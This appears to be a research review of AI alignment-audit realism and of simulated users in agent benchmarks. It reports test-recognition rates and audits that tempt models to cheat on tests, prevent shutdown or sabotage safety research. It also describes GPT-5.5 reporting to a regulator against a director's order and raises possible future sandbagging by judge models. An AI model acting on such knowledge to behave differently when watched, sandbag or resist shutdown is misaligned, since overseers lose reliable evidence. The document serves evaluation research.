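An audit can look artificial because the task is unusual or because the simulated files, tools and users are unconvincing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues separated the two causes (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They took ordinary tasks from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had an improved version of Petri simulate them. Most of the models they tested did worse than chance at picking the simulated session, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell the audits from real sessions, often because the stakes were high.

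Kissane and colleagues found a similar limit. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits that tempt a coding model to cheat on a test. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with these materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

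Real conversations can look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A perfect simulation of a harmful request would therefore be picked as the more realistic transcript less than half the time when paired with ordinary sessions.

### Critique and revision

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made audits more realistic by revising each of the auditor's actions before the target saw it.

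1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A separate copy of the target criticises whatever makes a draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it.
3. Another copy of the target compares the old and new drafts and keeps the one that looks more like real use. Each draft goes through two rounds of criticism and comparison.
4. The four surviving drafts compete in a knockout tournament, and the winner continues the audit.

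They ran 149 seeds on four targets. Each target also judged its own audits against two comparison sets of 20 real transcripts. One set came from WildChat and contained harmful requests and users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The other contained Claude Code sessions donated by research fellows. The last column of the table applies the AUC ceiling, which implies that total variation distance (TV) is at least 1 − √(2 × win rate).

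| Target and judge | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, revised audit | TV after revision is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.32 |

Revision helped with every target, but the audits remained easy to recognise. The minimum TVs do not account for sampling error and apply only to this mix of real transcripts. Each target's nearly 6,000 comparisons reuse the same 40 transcripts, and the Claude Code sessions came from just four people. Running more audits would not reduce the error from using so few transcripts and people.

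The rows can't be compared with one another because each has a different judge. In a related experiment with one auditor, standard audits won 66% of the time when the small model Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6, and 3% with Opus 4.7. The rate was probably highest with Haiku because it is a worse judge, not because its audits were more realistic.

For coding scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside a real harness, the software that gives a coding agent its system prompt, tools and reminders. The auditor still made up the tool results. Over 12 seeds and 12 rewordings, the harness raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini were only one or two points and could be due to chance. Combining the harness with four rounds of revision gave the highest win rate for all five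 targets, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. Gemini's gain from the harness disappeared when the judge no longer saw the harness's text, so the harness probably hadn't made the rest of the audit more convincing.

To remove the effect of unusual tasks, the researchers re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message and compared each with the original. Revision raised the simulations' win rate by 11 to 26 points, but for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 it stayed below 20% even with the best single method. The environments alone were therefore enough to identify most of these simulations. OpenAI's tool simulator reached 49.5% in a similar test, but it had access to the original session and a copy of the code.

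The re-creations also showed that the judge's rankings were sometimes inconsistent. In 13 of 250 cases, the judge preferred the real session to the harness version and the harness version to the standard one, but was split between the real session and the standard version. No single set of weights fits all three results. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since the judge compared each pair only once in each order.

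### Starting from a real session

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and let the auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation such as finding a colleague's password. Against the same comparison set, these audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they came from and 29% for audits invented from scratch.

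The 95% interval for the difference in win rate between continued and original sessions runs from −4.0 to +1.5 points. That would pass an equivalence test with a five-point tolerance, but the result covers only the win rate and ten source sessions. The judge also saw both the real opening and the simulated continuation. If it based its ranking mostly on the opening, the two win rates would be close even if the continuation were poor. Showing the judge two continuations of the same opening, as OpenAI did, is a stricter test.

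### Testing audits with the judge that shaped them

In the main experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, copies of one model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the final audit. This is a problem because revision removes the signs of testing that the model notices but can leave those it overlooks, so the win rate can rise faster than the audit's resemblance to real use. OpenAI's tool simulator had the same problem.

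Ahlqvist and colleagues studied one form of this bias in a separate experiment. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try different approaches, which typically produced five to nine versions of each audit. They then selected the version rated most realistic, which may have ranked first partly by luck. To correct for this, they used half of the comparisons to select a version and the other half to score it, then averaged over all 63,504 balanced ways to split the comparisons.

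| Target | Standard audit | Best version, same comparisons | Best version, held-out comparisons | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

For Sonnet 4.6, about half of the apparent gain from choosing the best version survived. For Opus 4.8, none of it did.

Comparing against held-out real transcripts removes the effect of luck with particular transcripts, but the same judge scores both halves of the split. If the judge never detects contradictory dates in a simulated file, it will miss them in both halves. Splitting the transcripts also wouldn't make the results for critique and revision more trustworthy, because the revision process never compares a draft with a real transcript.

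Changing the judge is a better check. Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Revision and the harness each still improved the win rate, and using both still gave the highest rate. The gains don't depend entirely on the quirks of one model, though two language models may miss the same things.

One of the researchers also rated 65 transcripts for signs that the target had recognised the test, and found fewer in the revised audits. This supports the claim that revision made targets express less suspicion, but it does not show that they were less suspicious or that the audits matched real use.

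A physicist would train a new classifier on revised audits and real sessions, then test it on transcripts that played no part in the revision. Nobody has published this test for these audits. Forty real transcripts are too few for it, because with only 20 held out, the measured success rate on real transcripts could be off by about 22 percentage points either way. The fellows donated about 3,000 Claude Code transcripts, which might be enough for training, but these come from four people, and a classifier could tell them from audits just by recognising those people's projects.

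Future judge models might also deliberately do badly at the realism test, according to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary of the same research. The win rate would then rise even though the judge could still tell simulated transcripts from real ones.

### When realism changes the test

Revision sometimes made an audit more realistic by removing what it was supposed to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had language models score how well each audit followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73. They traced the drop to GPT-5.5's role as critic. About 9% of its criticisms mentioned the audit's specific purpose, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The win rate still rose on seeds where the audits tested what they were supposed to, so departing from the seed does not explain the whole gain in realism.

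The revised audits were less blunt, built up more slowly and ran longer. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini, but fell for GPT-5.5.

In one standard audit, GPT-5.5 monitored a power station and found falsified emissions data. It alerted the regulator, then did so again after a director told it to stand down. In the revised audit, emissions stayed within the limits, the manager was reachable and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised one authorised alert and let management decide whether to make a report. This is better behaviour, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 would now act differently under the original conditions.

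Another seed, in which the target was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, revealed a weakness that the standard audit had missed. When the system prompt stated this purpose openly, Sonnet 4.6 refused to help nine times. The revised prompt resembled an ordinary online shop's, and Sonnet returned a ranked list of drug sellers before refusing on the next turn. Across all seeds, the number of audits in which Sonnet clearly went along with a harmful request or a user's mistaken view rose from 4 to 19.

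The revised audits are better for studying how a model handles subtle requests, but the standard ones may be better for studying what it does under extreme pressure, despite their lower win rate. Kissane and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tests when the audits became more realistic.

### Weighting audits of rare situations

Auditors deliberately make audits differ from real use. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 conversations, an audit with a realistic mix of situations would waste nearly all its effort. But oversampling rare situations makes the overall failure rate depend on the mix the auditor chooses. Across Lim and Neo's three scenarios, the share of audits that produced the behaviour being tested for ranged from 1% to 94%.

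Weights can correct the mix of situations in the audits if someone knows how common each situation is in deployment. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one of every 100,000 real conversations but makes up a tenth of the audits, and the target misbehaves in 30 of 100 audits of that situation. Each of these audits gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, and the situation contributes about three failures per million real conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly two to four. Observing 30 such failures in ordinary traffic would take about ten million conversations. If the estimate of how often the situation occurs is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated failure rate is wrong by the same factor.

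A classifier trained on whole transcripts would not provide these weights. It might give an audit a low weight because the situation is rare, which is a reason to count the audit less, or because a tool result looks fake, which is a reason to repair the audit. Comparing simulated and real sessions with the same task, as in the re-creations, helps separate these two cases.

Reweighting cannot add a situation that the auditor never invented, just as it cannot fill in the missing regions in simulated showers. A simulated situation that does not yet occur in real use gets a weight of zero, so matching today's traffic would discard it. Souly and colleagues note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. For those cases, the useful result is the unweighted failure rate within the situation.

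Correcting the mix also does not change how the target responds in the audits. If a model misbehaves in 30% of real cases but in only 10% of audits because it recognises the test, the weighted estimate will be a third of the true rate. Discarding audits in which the target voices suspicion would not reliably fix this, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and could also remove real evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also mention simulations in real deployment.

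## Simulated users compared with real people in agent benchmarks

Safety audits simulate users in situations that rarely occur. Benchmarks for customer-service agents also use simulated users, but for everyday requests such as returning a purchase. Researchers can therefore have real people make the same requests and see whether the agent does as well with them as with simulated users.

### Why a language model plays the customer

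Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a benchmark with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer, using an identity, goal and preferences that the agent cannot see. The model writes each customer message based on the conversation so far. When it ends the conversation, a program checks whether the company's database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer all the required information.

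A recorded conversation can't replace the simulated customer, because a new agent may ask something that the recorded customer never answered. Real people could answer, but *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that recruiting them for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. A simulator can repeat a task many times in different words. Such repeated runs showed that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but had only about a 25% chance of completing a task eight times out of eight. *J-tau* (2026) describes a newer version of the benchmark that adds telephone support and still uses simulated customers.

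### 451 people in the simulator's place

In their March 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues recruited three separate groups of people in the United States, 451 in total. Each group covered all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Participants played the customer described in the instructions and then rated the agent. GPT-5 screened out conversations in which the participant seemed careless, which may also have removed some realistically careless customers. The team then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks.

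They combined the results into an index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour, using measures such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, it scores

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H).

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7. Another score compares the agent's success rates at five levels of task difficulty, and the last compares people's and models' ratings of the agent.

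The table shows scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of any simulator, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was near the bottom.

| Score | People against people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
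| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

The simulators differed from people in four ways:

1. They were wordier and more uniformly polite. GPT-4o included a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages, and people did so in 15.3%.
2. They gave more details early on. To return an air purifier, one person sent fragments such as a name and postcode and needed eight messages. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three.
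3. Some hedged too much and others too little. People expressed uncertainty in 7.3% of messages, GPT-4o in 14.6%, and UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, in 3.0%.
4. They complained less and more often suggested another approach (19.1% of messages for GPT-4o and 8.4% for people). This measure counts such phrases in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

### The human ceiling

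Even a perfect simulator would score below 100, because two groups of people also differ from each other. With 33 tasks at each difficulty level and one conversation per task, chance alone would typically make the agent's success rates for two similar groups differ by about eight points per level. People's score of 91.9 for success rates is therefore about what equivalent groups would get. The right target for a simulator is the score that one group of people gets when compared with another, just as a comparison of two Geant4 samples sets the standard for a fast detector simulation.

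The ceiling of 92.7 may be slightly too high. People scored 97.4 for ratings, which implies that participants who had different conversations and rated them on three- to five-point scales differed by only 2.6% of the scale. That is plausible for group averages but not for individual tasks, and the team scored the simulators on individual tasks. If people agreed on individual tasks only as well as the simulators did, the ceiling would be about 89, still well above 76.0.

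The index also mixes differences that matter to a benchmark with others that may not. Communication style accounts for over 40% of DeepSeek's shortfall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a much lower index, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to its rates with people as the rates for different groups of people were to each other. Similarly, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions and found that the simulator that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users.

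### Success rates and ratings with real people

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 14 points in 495 conversations, although choosing the highest of 31 results exaggerates it somewhat. The agent completed less than 63.6% of the tasks with each of the four models trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

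A small difference in average success rate can hide larger differences on particular tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, based on five runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. With people in the United States as customers, the average success rate fell from 50% to 45.2%. But the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on the tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect, because the agent failed some of them all five times through bad luck.

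The failures also had different causes. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, compared with 24% of 45 failed conversations with people. A developer who relied on the simulator would spend too much effort fixing the agent's own mistakes and too little helping it handle customers' mistakes.

The results also depend on who the users are. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a certificate for a simulator has to specify the population it covers.

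Simulators also rated the agent differently from people. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% overall, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Using real people does not settle what counts as success either. Participants thought the task had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. Some participants may not have noticed an error in the database, but some of the benchmark's tasks are also faulty.

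### Comparing whole populations of users

The index compares averages, so it gives the same result whether 29% of users write only short messages or 29% of each user's messages are short. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, published in May 2026, presents a method that compares distributions. Mehri, Laban and colleagues took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal, and gave the goals to 24 simulators. The comparison has three steps.

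1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond, provide context and express themselves. It leaves out the topic.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the real and simulated embeddings together into 500 clusters.
3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the real and simulated shares of the clusters differ.

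If P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

It is 0 when the shares are equal. With natural logarithms, which the published values appear to use, it reaches 0.69 when the two populations have no clusters in common.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Best simulator | 0.246 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.411 (UserLM-8B) |
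| Best pair of simulators | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| Worst simulator | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With 5,000 conversations on each side, chance alone gives a divergence of about 0.025, so the method found essentially no difference between the two sets of real users. The gap for simulators was much larger. The overlap between UserLM-8B's training data and the test conversations may have improved its result for writing. Some of the gap may also come from the assistants, since the real users talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and users behave differently with different assistants.

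Mehri and colleagues tried to reduce the gap between simulated and real users by choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation. The best pairs reduced it by about 9% for coding and 3% for writing.

Better descriptions of individual users may help more. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write such descriptions, which reduced the divergence from 0.315 to 0.273. These values aren't comparable with those in the table, because with only 700 conversations per side in 500 clusters, chance alone could produce a divergence of about 0.2.

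### Listed features or a classifier

Mehri and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real from simulated users, but only to check that their embeddings contained useful information. Its accuracy ranged from 91% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator and task. Zhou and colleagues did not train such a classifier. Neither team used a classifier to reweight conversations.

The classifier was more sensitive than the clusters. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the classifier's accuracy of 94.7% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.89, while the divergence between clusters implies only 0.36. But the clusters are easier to interpret. Dividing a cluster's real share by its simulated share gives a density ratio, like the physicists' histogram weights. The team used these ratios to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too few terse commands and too many enthusiastic thanks.

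A list of features can miss a fault that nobody thought to include. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by giving simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. The behavioural part of the March index detected none of them, three other sets of measures each detected five or six, and the team's own set detected all ten. The team's set had an advantage because they also designed the faults.

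A classifier trained on full conversations has the opposite problem, since it may rely on differences that don't affect the agent. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's. If messages were independent, about one in 1,250 simulated conversations with eight customer messages would contain no dash. A classifier that used the punctuation would give each of these dash-free conversations a weight of about 1,100 and almost no weight to the rest, even if dashes had no effect on the agent's success.

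Neither leaving out the topic nor using all the text guarantees useful features. When Mehri and colleagues clustered whole conversations instead of behaviour descriptions, the divergence between GPT-5.4's simulated users and real users in coding fell from 0.248 to 0.054. It fell without the simulated users becoming more realistic, because the clusters mostly reflected subject matter and wording, which were similar because the simulators had received the real users' goals. The best features for reweighting are those that change how well the agent does. A team could look for them by editing one feature at a time, such as punctuation or vagueness, and rerunning the agent.

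### Counting rare customers more heavily

Suppose 30% of real customers are vague about what they want, but only 5% of simulated ones are. The agent succeeds with 80% of clear customers and 50% of vague ones. The simulated success rate is 78.5%, and the real rate is 71%. Weighting each vague simulated customer by 0.3/0.05 = 6 and each clear one by 0.7/0.95 ≈ 0.74 corrects the estimate to 71%, but reduces the effective sample size to 43% of the number of simulated customers.

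Weighting works only if vague simulated customers behave like vague real ones. If the simulated ones give a clear answer as soon as the agent asks, the agent might succeed with 65% of them, and the weighted estimate would be 75.5%. Weighting also can't correct for customers the simulator never produces, whether they are vague or get angry and repeat "wrong reservation" instead of helping the agent.

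The simulator would then have to change. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share of uncertain ones rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in the agent's success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. Reweighting could correct some of these proportions afterwards, but only for behaviour that the new instructions produce.

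### Weights that multiply from message to message

The example weights each customer by one trait. Correcting everything the customer writes is much harder. As with the simulated runs of Grover and colleagues, the weight of a whole conversation is a product, with one factor for each customer message. Each factor is the probability that a person would write that message at that point, divided by the probability that the simulator would. This formula follows from how τ-bench generates conversations, but neither user study applies it.

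Correcting for politeness alone quickly reduces precision. GPT-4o's messages are polite 49.0% of the time and people's 15.3%, so a polite message has a weight of 0.31 and any other message a weight of 1.66. If messages were independent, correcting one message would leave an effective sample size that is 69% of the actual one, correcting eight would leave 5%, and correcting 20 would leave less than 0.1%.

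Reweighting a single reply is safer because it requires only one ratio and the simulator hasn't yet influenced the conversation. A team can take the opening of a real conversation, have the simulator write the next message many times, and compare these messages with what people write at the same point. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, similarly distinguishes between predicting a shopper's next action from a real situation and letting the simulator run freely, which allows its deviations to accumulate.

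Over a whole conversation, an impatient message may lead the agent to skip a question and make a mistake, which makes the customer angrier. If the simulated customer is always patient, the simulated conversations never reach that point, so the classifier has no simulated examples to learn the later weights from. Weighting a single reply avoids this problem, but it can show only how the agent responds to the next message, not whether it completes the task.

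Weighting by one trait, as in the example with vague customers, avoids the multiplication and still gives a success rate for the whole task. The trait should be fixed before the conversation starts, for instance in the simulator's instructions. Anger would be a poor choice because the agent can cause it. If a new agent makes fewer mistakes, fewer customers will get angry, but weights learned with the old agent would not account for that change.
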